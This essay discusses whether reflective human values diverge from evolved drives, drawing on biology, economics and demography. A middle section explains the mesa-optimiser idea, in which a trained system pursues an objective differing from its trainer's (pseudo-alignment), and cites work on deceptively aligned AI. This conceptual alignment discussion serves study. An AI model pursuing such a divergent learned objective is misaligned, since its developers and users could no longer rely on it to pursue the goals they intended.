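# Can technological civilisation be a value that human biological drives do not share?

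## What does it mean to say that drives and civilisation want different things?

Natural selection produced human beings, yet many of them live in ways that leave few or no descendants. For example, a couple in their late twenties may both be training as research scientists. Doctorates and temporary posts will fill their next ten years, and they use contraception so that both can finish. They love each other, have sex, want to be good at their work, and hope it will add to a body of knowledge that will outlast them. Several writers on evolution, psychology and artificial intelligence have concluded from lives like these that people who think about what they are doing can come to hold values that their inherited motives do not contain. They suggest that a scientific and industrial civilisation may be one of those values.

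Some of the terms in this argument have looser meanings in everyday speech. *Natural selection* is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving copies of the genes behind them become more common. *Fitness* is how well a gene or its carrier does at leaving copies in later generations. *Inclusive fitness* also counts the copies that relatives carry, to the extent that the carrier has helped those relatives. An aunt who helps to bring up four nieces can therefore still add to her inclusive fitness. The couple may still add to theirs too, because they have only put off having children, which usually reduces fitness less than refusing to have them.

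A *drive* is an evolved motive, such as hunger, lust, fear or the wish for status, that moves a person without any thought of fitness. It doesn't determine how the person satisfies it. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution supplied the hunger, and the person worked out that there was a slice of Swiss cheese in the fridge. A drive aims at a *proxy*, something that used to go along with fitness, as sex did with having children. *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger Dynomight, uses seven such aims from a 2010 psychological model, none of which is to have as many great-grandchildren as possible. The seven are meeting bodily needs such as food and warmth, staying safe, having friends and family, being esteemed by others, finding a mate, keeping one, and looking after children.

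A *reflective value* is something a person still thinks worth pursuing after considering where their attachment to it came from and what they must give up for it. The two scientists might come to believe that their love of discovery grew out of plain curiosity and a taste for prestige, and that it will probably mean not having a second child. If they still think discovery worth pursuing, it is a reflective value of theirs. Reflective values need not be lofty or opposed to the drives. Most parents who reflect on their love for their children still think it worthwhile, so their drives and reflective values agree in this case.

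Philosophers also distinguish a *final value*, which a person values for its own sake, from an *instrumental value*, which a person values for what it brings. Money is the usual example of an instrumental value. *Technological civilisation* here means a large society with accumulated science, industry and institutions that outlast its members. It is a peculiar thing to value because nobody encounters the whole of it, and a scientist can care about an experiment or a laboratory without valuing the civilisation as a whole.

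### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped human drives.
2. The drives aim at proxies, such as sweet food, sex and standing, and do not aim at fitness.
3. People can reflect on their drives and sometimes override them.
4. Together, people who do so pursue things at which no drive aims, such as a science or a system of law.
5. So technological civilisation may be a value that the drives do not share.

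The first two premises belong to biology and are the least disputed. *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*, from the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, includes the psychologist's observation that if people literally strove to copy their genes, men would queue to donate sperm and women would pay to get their eggs to infertile couples. Hardly anyone does either. Common experience supports the third premise less well than it seems to. Anyone who has kept to a diet has overridden something, but a dieter who refuses cake out of vanity has let one drive beat another, and may have learned from reflection only which of the two was stronger.

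The argument depends mostly on premise 4. People also produce traffic jams together, though no drive aims at them and nobody values them. The premise supports the conclusion only if "pursue" means that at least some people aim at the science or the legal system itself, and would be sorry to lose it even if their own salaries and reputations were safe. The wish for status may well have got them started, but a person can acquire another aim while seeking status and keep it when their status no longer depends on it. The four premises do not establish whether people often do this, which is a question of fact.

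The conclusion is only that technological civilisation may be a value that human biological drives do not share. This is weaker than saying that the drives oppose it; lust, for example, does not oppose particle physics. The usual slogan that drives and civilisation "want" different things is shorthand, since a civilisation has no wants of its own. The claim is that what moves people unreflectively can differ from what they judge worth pursuing.

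A shorter version of the argument circulates among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an artificial system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In Dynomight's version, evolution is an "outer optimiser", a process that selects or trains a system, and it selects for reproductive fitness. People are "inner optimisers", systems that such a process produces and that pursue aims of their own; they do what feels good. That once led to children, but birth rates are now falling nearly everywhere, so evolution failed, and the makers of AI should take warning. This version needs only premises 1 and 2 and a fact about birth rates. It would apply equally to a species that never reflected on anything or built anything, if that species were given contraceptives.

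### Two gaps

Distinguishing two gaps makes the difference between the two versions easier to see. The *first gap* is between what natural selection favours and what people's drives aim at. The *second gap* is between what those drives aim at and what people value on reflection. Either gap can exist without the other, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

A drive can fail to serve reproduction without conflicting with what a person values, as with eating sweets. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, says that nobody deliberately pursuing inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies because they taste good, and someone who has thought it over and still likes cookies has no conflict with the drive. The reverse can happen when a married man turns down an affair. The affair might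 well have given him more children, so lust and selection would have pushed the same way, but he may have refused because of a promise he thinks he ought to keep. In a film clip from the publisher Macmillan, Pinker makes the general point that people can want to sleep around or strangle their rivals, but explaining why they want these things does not mean that they have to act on them.

Contraception, the favourite example in this literature, is mainly the same kind of case as the cookies. It breaks the link between sex and children while still satisfying the desire for sex. Pinker, who has chosen to have no children, says in the Macmillan clip that people who make his choice have not "all surmounted human nature"; contraceptives simply let them carry out some of their desires without the biological outcome that used to follow. Elsewhere, in a passage that the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter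 also includes, he imagines an ancestral savanna with trees that bore birth-control pills. Humans might then have evolved to find the pills as frightening as a venomous spider. If that is right, people take the pill easily because it was absent from their evolutionary past, and taking it requires no special strength of mind.

But sex is not the only drive involved. Dynomight also lists looking after children, and a couple who never have any may leave that drive unsatisfied. Dynomight gives two readings of the falling birth rate. On one, selection gave people aims that together no longer lead to fitness, and people pursue those aims as keenly as ever. On the other, people do not care enough about parenting, since most people in the West could have more children if they wanted them. Neither reading by itself involves a reflective value. A couple might have fewer children because parenting competes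 with other drives and their substitutes, such as comfort, status and television.

So if the second gap appears anywhere in the two scientists' lives, it is in their ten years of training. To tell whether it does, we would need to know how far the training frustrated their drives and whether it satisfied some other drive in compensation.

### What "rebel" would have to mean

The idea that contraception defies our genes owes much to the biologist Richard Dawkins. *The Selfish Gene* (1976) treats organisms as vehicles for their genes. Dawkins ended the first edition by stating that human beings alone "can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". In notes he added in 1989, he wrote that "we do so in a small way every time we use contraception", and he saw no reason why people should not rebel in a large way too.

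If rebelling means only doing something that leaves fewer copies of one's genes, then a man who overeats and dies early of a heart attack is a rebel, and so is a moth that flies into a candle flame. Dawkins must have meant more than that. In a debate with the biologist Steven Rose, Pinker describes what the extra ingredient could be. One part of the mind is sexual desire, and another reasons about cause and effect. Once contraceptives exist, the reasoning part can work out that people can enjoy sex without having children. A couple who use contraceptives understand the usual result of sex and arrange to avoid it, but they defy only a statistical tendency, which neither of them ever felt as an order. In a larger and harder rebellion, a person would refuse what a drive urges, with some grasp of where the urge came from, for the sake of something that the person judges to be worth more. This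 is the second gap in action, and the argument about civilisation requires this sense of "rebel".

Rose rejected the small rebellion too. Genes had a hand in building both the urge to reproduce and the wish for sex without reproduction, he told Pinker, and to set one against the other is to let bits of the mind "float free" in the manner of Descartes, who held mind and body to be separate substances. About origins Rose is surely right. It is less clear that anything follows about aims. In the Macmillan clip Dawkins accepts the same premise and keeps his conclusion: natural selection made brains big enough for certain Darwinian tasks, and brains of that size incidentally allow their owners to tell their genes, in Pinker's phrase, to go jump in the lake. A burglar may have learned about locks from a locksmith. What the rebellion needs is a capacity that people now use for ends other than those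 that made it spread, and Rose's objection leaves that possibility standing. (The psychologist Keith Stanovich later built a theory of rationality on this thought, with the person as a robot that, as a review in Prospect puts it, may start to pursue its own objectives.)

### Three doubts

It is hard to describe anyone as rebelling against natural selection, because it has no intentions. In *Gene-juggling*, the philosopher Mary Midgley objected to Dawkins that "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". Writers who use the rebellion argument mostly concede this. Dynomight calls talk of what evolution "tries" to do shorthand for the fact that some genes leave more copies than others and so get further chances to be copied. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* describes evolution as "a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce".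 The Read the Sequences essay adds that even when a tool has a designer, the purpose is in the designer's mind and not in the tool, so a screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a different screw.

The first two premises still hold when stated literally. The first gap is then between the effects that made a trait spread and the things that people with the trait now pursue, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended anything. Words such as "failure" and "tyranny" are harder to justify. If selection has no aims, childless people have not failed it, and at most one side in a conflict between selection and civilisation has aims.

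It is also unclear whether anyone values civilisation for itself. The two scientists may value it only as a means to medicine, interesting colleagues and a pension. They may also want status. Dynomight says that the essay on drives was "presumably" written out of a desire for status or affiliation, and that knowing this did not change the desire. The persistence of science and its institutions does not prove that people value them, either. Blackmore (1996), in a lecture at the London School of Economics, developed Dawkins's idea of the *meme*, a tune, skill or belief that passes from person to person by imitation. Memes that are good at getting copied become common, whether or not they help the genes of the people who copy them or make those people happy. Blackmore's theory predicts that people will make sacrifices simply to spread the ideas they hold. By extension, a researcher who gives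 up a family to publish might be an example of successful copying rather than evidence of a considered judgement. The theory is speculative (Blackmore grants that no one knows how brains store memes), but it describes how a civilisation could grow for centuries without anyone valuing it for itself.

The last doubt concerns the word "we". Dawkins explained it in a 1989 note as "We, that is our brains", which does not help much, since hunger and lust are in the brain too. Tom Clark, in a review of Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion*, asks whether people can separate their own purposes from what they were "designed" to want. The desire for autonomy might be inherited from ancestors who won contests for status and mates, and Western culture also praises it, so the would-be rebel could be acting on genes and upbringing the whole time.

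A comment on Steven Byrnes's post *Inner alignment in the brain* tentatively takes the opposite view. It grants that people are misaligned from evolution's point of view, but says "we are the inner optimizers", so people naturally want their own goals to win. Byrnes, who models the brain as a planning system repeatedly steered by signals from older structures, agreed only in part. When a new food tastes wonderful, those signals install a new goal, and Byrnes considers that a delightful part of life. But Byrnes did not welcome the prospect of reading nihilistic philosophers and ceasing to care about the future. These reactions do not place the boundary of the self between drives and thought, since Byrnes welcomes a change that came from the drives and fears one that might come from thought.

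## Why did natural selection give people drives instead of a wish for descendants?

Human beings have separate appetites for sugar, sex and status instead of a single wish to leave as many descendants as possible. That wish looks like the simplest motive natural selection could have produced. A person who had it would not need the separate appetites, and would eat, court and make friends exactly as much as each helped them leave descendants. People did not evolve this way partly because of how selection works and partly because of how little their ancestors could have known.

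### How selection shapes a motive

Suppose a genetic difference made some members of an ancestral population like sweet tastes slightly more than others did. They ate more ripe fruit and, because calories were scarce, slightly more of them survived the lean months. Their children inherited the liking, and over many generations this process gave nearly everyone a sweet tooth, without anyone having to try to leave descendants.

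Small reproductive advantages compound quickly. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, repeats a textbook example in which two genetic types start with ten individuals each. One type leaves three surviving offspring per individual and the other leaves four. After seven generations, the second type makes up almost 90 per cent of the population.

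These figures are averages. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) treats fitness as a property of a design, so one healthy animal drowning young is not evidence against its design. A trait is an *adaptation* if, in the past, individuals with the trait left more offspring than individuals without it, because of the trait. By this definition, the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce today.

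Conception fixes a person's genes, so the selection that shaped them took place before that person's life began. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, conclude that present conditions play no part in explaining people's current drives. Selection involves no foresight. It also cannot, in their words as quoted on LessWrong, "see" an individual in a particular situation and adjust the behaviour to suit.

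People instead inherit responses to cues. Symons points out that men cannot have inherited a detector for a woman's age itself, because nobody can see age directly. Selection could only favour responses to visible features that correlated with age for a very long time. In societies that use contraception, women look youthful for longer than ancestral women did, so those features are now a poorer guide to age.

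*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates the same process on a computer. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, with random mutations. This function is a rule that determines which experiences count as rewarding, and the agent spends its life learning how to get more of them. Agents have offspring, and they die of old age or hunger. Unlike some earlier simulations, this one has no central routine that scores the agents and chooses the winners, so a reward function can become common only if the agents that carry it survive and reproduce.

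### Brains that came before the idea of fitness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, explained this biology for general readers in two essays of 2007. In his Read the Sequences essay on cookies, he borrows Tooby and Cosmides's contrast between an "adaptation-executer" and a "fitness-maximizer". An adaptation-executer responds in ways that worked for its ancestors, whereas a fitness-maximizer would work out what leaves the most copies of its genes now and do that.

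Yudkowsky uses the taste bud to show how easily people confuse the two. It exists because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced. Physically, it is a molecular sensor connected to learning circuits, and it makes its owner want more of whatever tasted good. For someone surrounded by cheap chocolate, it may lead to a larger waist, fewer dates and fewer children, the opposite of the effect that made it evolve. The eater decides what eating chocolate means. Yudkowsky likes the taste, wishes that chocolate did less harm, and would be content to have either the chocolate or his own biochemistry redesigned. That is a judgement about a drive, and the history of the taste bud does not settle whether the judgement is right.

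He also warns against the popular assumption that modern people simply do what would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band. People eat chocolate, which their ancestors did not have, because they respond to sweetness, not because they have worked out what would have helped those ancestors reproduce.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why natural selection did not produce a fitness-maximiser, a creature whose only goal is to leave descendants. Such a creature would have sex only to reproduce. Yudkowsky rejects the objection that it would starve without hunger, because it would eat as long as it knew that starving creatures leave no descendants. In principle, an explicit belief of this kind could replace any drive, including curiosity.

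Yudkowsky argues that people have drives instead of a wish for descendants because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. A fox cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it have cubs in spring, but it can find fat delicious and learn where to get it. When the ancestors of human beings began to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get the things they already found rewarding. Selection makes small changes to what already works, and adding the ability to plan was a far smaller change than replacing the existing rewards with one explicit goal, as a programmer might have done. Yudkowsky describes the result as one goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

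In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander points out that reptiles and australopithecines could feel sexual pleasure but were nowhere near understanding the concept of an allele, one of the alternative versions of a gene. Biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century.

This explains why nobody started out with a wish to maximise inclusive fitness. It is less convincing for a simpler wish, to have as many living grandchildren as possible, because that wish requires no knowledge of genetics. People have presumably understood for a very long time that sex leads to babies and that babies need food. If the wish for a large family had produced larger families than every other motive did, selection would have had many generations to strengthen it. So there must be some further reason why it did not replace the other motives.

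### What a person who wanted only descendants would get wrong

Economists use *utility* for whatever a chooser tries to make as large as possible, and in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why human utility does not consist of offspring alone. Their answer is that evolution and the individual supply different information. Food has kept animals alive throughout evolutionary history, and checking this would take an individual a lot of effort for no benefit. But the individual can see where the food is today, which no inherited response could specify. A liking for food, combined with a mind that works out how to get it, uses both kinds of information.

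Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give the idea a simple mathematical form. An individual may accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. The individual's probability of success, meaning living long enough to reproduce, is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, so the best rule is to accept whenever *p* − *q* is above zero. The individual does not know *p* or *q*, so it uses clues to form an estimate *δ* of *p* − *q*. If success is worth 1 and *y* is the pleasure of eating for its own sake, the individual accepts whenever *y* + *δ* is above zero.

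If the individual reads every clue perfectly, the best value of *y* is zero. It should care only about success, because any pleasure in eating would lead it astray. If it misreads clues, some other value of *y* almost always does better. Suppose a forager underrates every meal by 0.05. A meal that would raise the chance of success by 0.03 then seems to lower it by 0.02, so the forager skips it. A pleasure in eating worth 0.05 would correct every such decision. Real errors vary from one occasion to the next, so a real appetite can only be a compromise between the different corrections they require.

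Samuelson and Swinkels think it would have been vastly harder for selection to improve the forager's beliefs than to adjust his tastes. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever diet works out best, however complicated the chemistry. An inborn understanding of vitamin A would need far more to go right by chance. People couldn't learn enough from experience either, because nobody has time to discover by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births.

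Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, show how poorly such learning would work. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one offspring with probability 1/3. Option B reverses the odds. A person who cares only about offspring sees one result from each, picks whichever gave more, and tosses a coin if they gave the same. That person picks B, the worse option, a third of the time. Someone with an inherited taste for A always chooses A and has 5/3 offspring on average, against 14/9 for the person who had to learn. The difference is about 7 per cent a generation, so if the two lines start at the same size, the one with the inherited taste will be about twice as large as the other after ten generations.

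These models also suggest that finding a step towards having children pleasurable in itself is most useful when people could not have worked out the step's benefit for themselves. A person who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship for its own sake.

These models still allow a wish for offspring, as long as it isn't the only motive. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the individual must still put a positive value on success, and in Rayo and Robson's simplest solution, utility is offspring plus a further amount that depends on what the person does. This fits people rather well, since many of them want children. Sotala lists a desire for sex, a desire to have children and a desire to look after children, including other people's, and holds that people have each of these for its own sake. Selection seems to have produced a limited wish for descendants,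 as one motive among many.

People find cashews on the coffee table hard to resist and cashews in the pantry easy to leave alone. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this difference could have been useful. Ancestral hunters could judge fairly well whether today's hunt was too dangerous, because they could watch the herds, but they could not safely conclude from several good years that famine would never return. If cravings grow stronger when food is within reach, people decide whether to hunt mostly by judgement, but eat even when they judge that they don't need to. If so, selection can produce inner conflict even when the environment has not changed, and a dieter's feeling torn in front of a cake is not enough to show that anything other than evolved motives is at work.

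### How proxies fail

A proxy works only while it tracks fitness, and the link can break even among people who live nothing like modern city-dwellers. Symons cites a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, and it plainly damaged their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, all for a twelve-hour supply. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men found it harder to get wives. Symons explains the smoking by pointing out that the drugs act on brain systems that selection shaped in their absence. He therefore doesn't need to look for a hidden benefit, as a biologist who expects all behaviour to serve reproduction would.

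In other cases the proxy is sound but people pursue it too far. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, regard each human goal as a different approximation to fitness. They think the goals approximate it better in balance than when a person takes any one to excess, as in addiction. Having many drives would then be a partial safeguard, since hunger, fear and affection all pull a person away from the drug. Their short commentary relies on examples rather than measurements, but it gives another reason why several limited motives might outlast a single strong one.

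An example with invented numbers shows the effect of contraception. Suppose a couple has sex 100 times a year for 20 years, and each act has a 0.003 chance of leading to a birth. On average, they will have 2,000 × 0.003 = 6 births. A contraceptive that cuts the chance by 95 per cent, to 0.00015, reduces the average to 0.3 births, so most such couples will have no children. They still have sex 2,000 times, so their sex drive is satisfied as before.

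(Samuelson and Swinkels quote a figure of about 2 per cent for the chance of a birth from a random sexual encounter. Over 2,000 acts that would come to 40 births, which no couple could have, because pregnancy and nursing take up so much of the time. The figure of 0.003 should be read as an average over those periods too.)

If the couple also have a separate wish for two children, they stop using the contraceptive until their second child is born and then start again. Without it they can expect 0.3 births a year, so two births take a little under seven years on average. Over the remaining thirteen years or so, contraceptive failures add about 0.2 births.

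| The couple's motives | Births without contraception | Births with contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Sex drive only | 6 | 0.3 |
| Sex drive and a wish for two children | 6 | about 2.2 |

The table assumes that couples without the contraceptive have no other way to limit their families, so the wish for two children doesn't affect the number of births until the contraceptive arrives. After that, the wish accounts for nearly all births. A better contraceptive would reduce the first couple's births to zero and the second couple's to two. The table's assumption is too strong, however, because foragers kept their families small by other means, as Sotala notes.

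A couple with only a sex drive could reach old age childless without missing anything they wanted, while a couple who wanted two children and had none would have failed by their own standard. Contraception does not change people's wish for children. The pill alone therefore doesn't show that human motives have stopped leading to descendants, because that inference ignores the motive that aims most directly at having them.

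### Outer and inner optimisers

The language of outer and inner optimisers that Dynomight used comes from a machine learning paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted to distinguish what a system is good for from what it pursues. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it searches for nothing; its designer did the searching. Useful behaviour alone therefore doesn't prove that something is an optimiser, because that depends on what happens inside it.

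Training a neural network also means searching its possible settings for ones that do well on some measure. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and its measure the base objective. If the search finds a network that itself searches through plans, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", and its own objective the mesa-objective. The base optimiser is the outer one and the mesa-optimiser is the inner one. The mesa-objective is whichever objective happened to give good results in training, rather than one that somebody wrote down.

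The paper's example is a program that learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the trainer cannot use scores to tell a program that aims at doors from one that aims at red things. Then the program enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it heads for the red objects, it was what the paper calls *pseudo-aligned*: its objective agreed with the trainer's in the training mazes but differed from it elsewhere. The program may still be as skilful as ever at getting through a maze.

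Hubinger and colleagues then apply these terms to evolution and human beings, as Dynomight does. Most organisms are like the bottle cap. A plant, for example, carries out responses that served its ancestors and does not search for anything. Human brains do search, so people can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. But most people place no explicit value on how common their alleles are, so a person's plans can succeed and still leave few copies of that person's alleles. The paper's tentative example is a decision not to have children.

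The framework adds a useful condition to Yudkowsky's account, which is that a drive aims at a proxy in the full sense only if its owner can look for new ways of satisfying it, as people can and plants cannot. The analogy with evolution supports no more than that. According to a footnote, it is evocative but would not survive intense scrutiny. The term that the paper hoped to replace, "optimization daemons", had come out of discussions about humans and evolution.

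### Is fitness a target at all?

Kaj Sotala argues that fitness was never the target of natural selection. If selection has no target, human drives can hardly be proxies for it, and people can hardly have missed it.

Sotala imagines breeding moths for pale wings. A single gene has a light allele and a dark allele, and the light allele has a frequency of 0.6 in a population of 100 moths. Thirty-six moths carry two light alleles, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light alleles breed. Three quarters of the mixed moths (36) and half of the moths with two dark alleles (8) also look pale enough to breed.

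Each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene. The moths with two light alleles supply 3,600 light copies, the mixed moths supply 1,800 of each kind, and the remaining 8 moths supply 800 dark copies. The total is 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, so the frequency of the light allele has risen from 0.6 to 0.675. The original moths had 120 light alleles and 80 dark ones, so the light allele has a fitness of 5,400 / 120 = 45 and the dark allele has a fitness of 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. Average fitness also rises. If the moths mate at random and the breeder's standards stay the same, the share that breeds will rise from 80 per cent to about 84 per cent in the next generation.

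The breeder was still aiming at pale moths, not fitness. The two figures measure how strongly the breeding favoured one allele over the other. If the breeder had preferred dark wings, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness, because the allele that gets chosen has higher fitness by definition. The same equations apply if birds do the choosing.

The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Pale peppered moths were better hidden in England until factories blackened the cities. Dark moths were then better hidden, until the air cleared and the pale ones came back. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If a few plants in a population of fruiting bushes grow trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread until only trees are left. The trees then shade one another and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit. In some bacteria, the favoured traits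 change in a cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. Once every survivor is immune, bacteria that stop making the poison save energy and take over. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and once none of the bacteria have it, the poison becomes an advantage again. Sotala concludes that selection has favoured a long series of different traits, and that this history contains no single goal that humans were supposed to adopt.

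A commenter on Sotala's essay accepts most of the biology but denies that the breeder and the birds are alike. The breeder's preference for pale wings comes first and determines the fitness of the light allele. In the wild, soot on the trees first determines which moths survive and reproduce, and the colour of the population follows. Since the population becomes pale or dark depending on which colour helps moths survive and breed, reproduction describes the process better than either colour does. This seems to me right as an explanation, because it lets a biologist who knows how dirty the trees are predict the moths' colour, but it doesn't mean that anyone or anything intended reproduction.

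Sotala accepted the weaker claim that behaviour which once served fitness continues after it has stopped doing so, but rejected the stronger claim that people now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured. People still want sex, want children and take care of them, Sotala argued, even if they weigh these against their other desires differently from before. The commenter answered that the argument had only ever depended on the weaker claim. The first gap also depends only on that claim.

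### Do human numbers show that evolution succeeded?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, keeps reproductive success as the goal and argues that humanity has met it. If a typical great ape species scores 1 for its number of gene copies, humans score more than 10,000, and they reached that number in a geologically short time. If intelligence tended to turn people away from reproduction, Cannell would expect archaeologists to have found the remains of earlier civilisations whose builders became too intelligent to have children, but they have found none. The fact that some individuals leave no descendants does not weaken the argument, since in many species only a small fraction ever reproduce.

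The missing ruins are weak evidence because, as a commenter pointed out, we would also expect to find none if no other species on Earth had ever become intelligent enough to build a city. The population figures are stronger evidence, and nobody in the debate disputed that there are a great many people.

The main reply, from a commenter called TekhneMakre, was that selection within a species favours genes that increase their *share* of the gene pool, whether or not the species becomes more numerous. For example, gene A might help its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of it makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B might hold back its carriers but help everyone. A would spread to the whole population, even if the population shrank to nothing as a result, and B would disappear. A large population is therefore not evidence that its members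 pursue what selection favoured in them. Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole populations and species, which limits the spread of genes like A. TekhneMakre thought such selection was far too weak to have shaped human beings much.

The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where TekhneMakre put more weight on what people do with the chances they have. Like Pinker, TekhneMakre noted how few men care to donate sperm, and added that very many couples who could raise a child avoid pregnancy. TekhneMakre also reported revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre. Alexander had similarly written in his Astral Codex Ten post that he wanted children because he likes them and felt some vague moral obligation, and that he had no wish to supply hundreds of sperm banks.

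Cannell gave the counterexample of men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, a few of whom have committed crimes to do it. Cannell also argued that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as directly as anyone could before the concept existed. TekhneMakre agreed that a few people, including habitual sperm donors, do pursue fitness, but would not count a rich man with a large family, because he could have had far more children if that had been his goal.

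Much of this disagreement is about words. Cannell measures the success of a species, while TekhneMakre is talking about what individuals try to do, so they can both be right about the same population. Whether "evolution's goal" is the number of copies or their share is also partly a question of wording, and TekhneMakre eventually gave up the idea that evolution has goals in the way a planner does. That left a distinction between two kinds of misalignment. If a process selects for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another, the planner is "selection-misaligned". If one agent makes another that acts against the first agent's goals, the second agent is "values-misaligned". People can be selection-misaligned with the process that produced them, but not values-misaligned with it, because it has no values.

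But whether people usually leave more copies of their genes when they know they easily could is a factual question, whatever words we choose. The evidence from sperm banks suggests that they don't, which is enough to establish the first gap whatever the size of the human population. The balance between selection within species and selection between them is also a question for biology, as is how long human numbers will hold up. Cannell would count only the record so far, and thinks any forecast of decline assumes what it has to prove. TekhneMakre replies that people's intentions are already part of the record, and that some people openly hope for a future in which DNA no longer matters.

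## Do birth control and falling birth rates show a divergence?

The human population is still growing, but the birth rate has fallen to about the level at which growth eventually stops. This fall is weaker evidence than it looks that people have diverged from natural selection, although writers who hold that view often use it as their main evidence. People could have few children on average and still leave as many descendants in the long run as they can. Researchers have tested that possibility by following the descendants of more than 13,000 Swedes for most of a century.

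### How far birth rates have fallen

Demographers usually report the *total fertility rate*, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life if birth rates at each age stayed as they are now. Where few people die young, a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a world rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the same edition shows more than half of all countries and areas below 2.1 and projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

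The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility", which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. To replace its population, the world needs a slightly higher fertility rate than a rich country does, because more people in poor countries die before they can have children. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists put the global replacement rate close to 2.20 children per woman and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Recent data from 37 countries show about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

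The date when global fertility drops below replacement is uncertain. Estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child per woman, and the error in the statistics can be larger than that. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* notes that the economists therefore do not insist on 2026.

They were more surprised by where births have fallen. They fitted a model to fertility data from 236 countries since 1950, separating a trend common to all of them from each country's own trend. The common trend peaked in 1978. The countries' own trends now drive fertility down, and 219 of these are negative and none is levelling off. They say most of the fall has happened outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. A couple of research scientists who put off having children are therefore not typical of the people behind the recent decline.

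The decline also doesn't require many people to give up on parenthood. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that because children come in whole numbers, a small change is enough to move a generation's average from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. The average falls by that much if every second woman has one child fewer than she would have had, and most of those women may still be mothers.

Postponing births also lowers the total fertility rate, even if nobody ends up with a smaller family. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age of mothers at birth rises steadily by one year over a decade. Some births that would have fallen within the decade now come after it, and the measured rate drops to about 1.8. When the postponing stops, the rate returns to 2. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, avoid this distortion by comparing women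 by when they were born. They find that completed families have also become smaller and that more women have no children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound once the timing effects fade.

### What a falling average leaves open

Selection depends on how people's fitness compares with that of the rest of the population. Suppose that carriers of one version of a gene have six children on average and everyone else has five. If the two groups start equal in size, the carriers will make up 54.5 per cent of the next generation. If both averages fall by three quarters, to 1.5 and 1.25, the carriers' share will still be 54.5 per cent. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, make the general point that selection depends on variation in relative fitness, not on the mean number of surviving children.

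A fall in the average number of children does not by itself show that people are doing badly by the standard of natural selection. A mother of two whose neighbours have one child each may be doing better by that standard than her great-grandmother, who had five children while her neighbours had six.

A more careful argument is that most couples in rich countries could easily raise another child and know it, so if another child would give them a larger share of later generations, they are passing up fitness by not having one. But an extra child might not have that effect. Suppose one couple has six children, who inherit little and have one child each. Another couple has two children, spends heavily on their schooling and leaves them a house each, and each child goes on to raise four children. The second couple has eight grandchildren, two more than the first. Biologists call this a trade-off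 between the quantity and quality of offspring, where "quality" means the offspring's own ability to reproduce.

If modern parents face a trade-off this steep, their small families might be what a fitness-maximiser would choose. In that case, falling birth rates would be no evidence for the first gap, between what selection favours and what our drives lead us to pursue.

### Two explanations of small families

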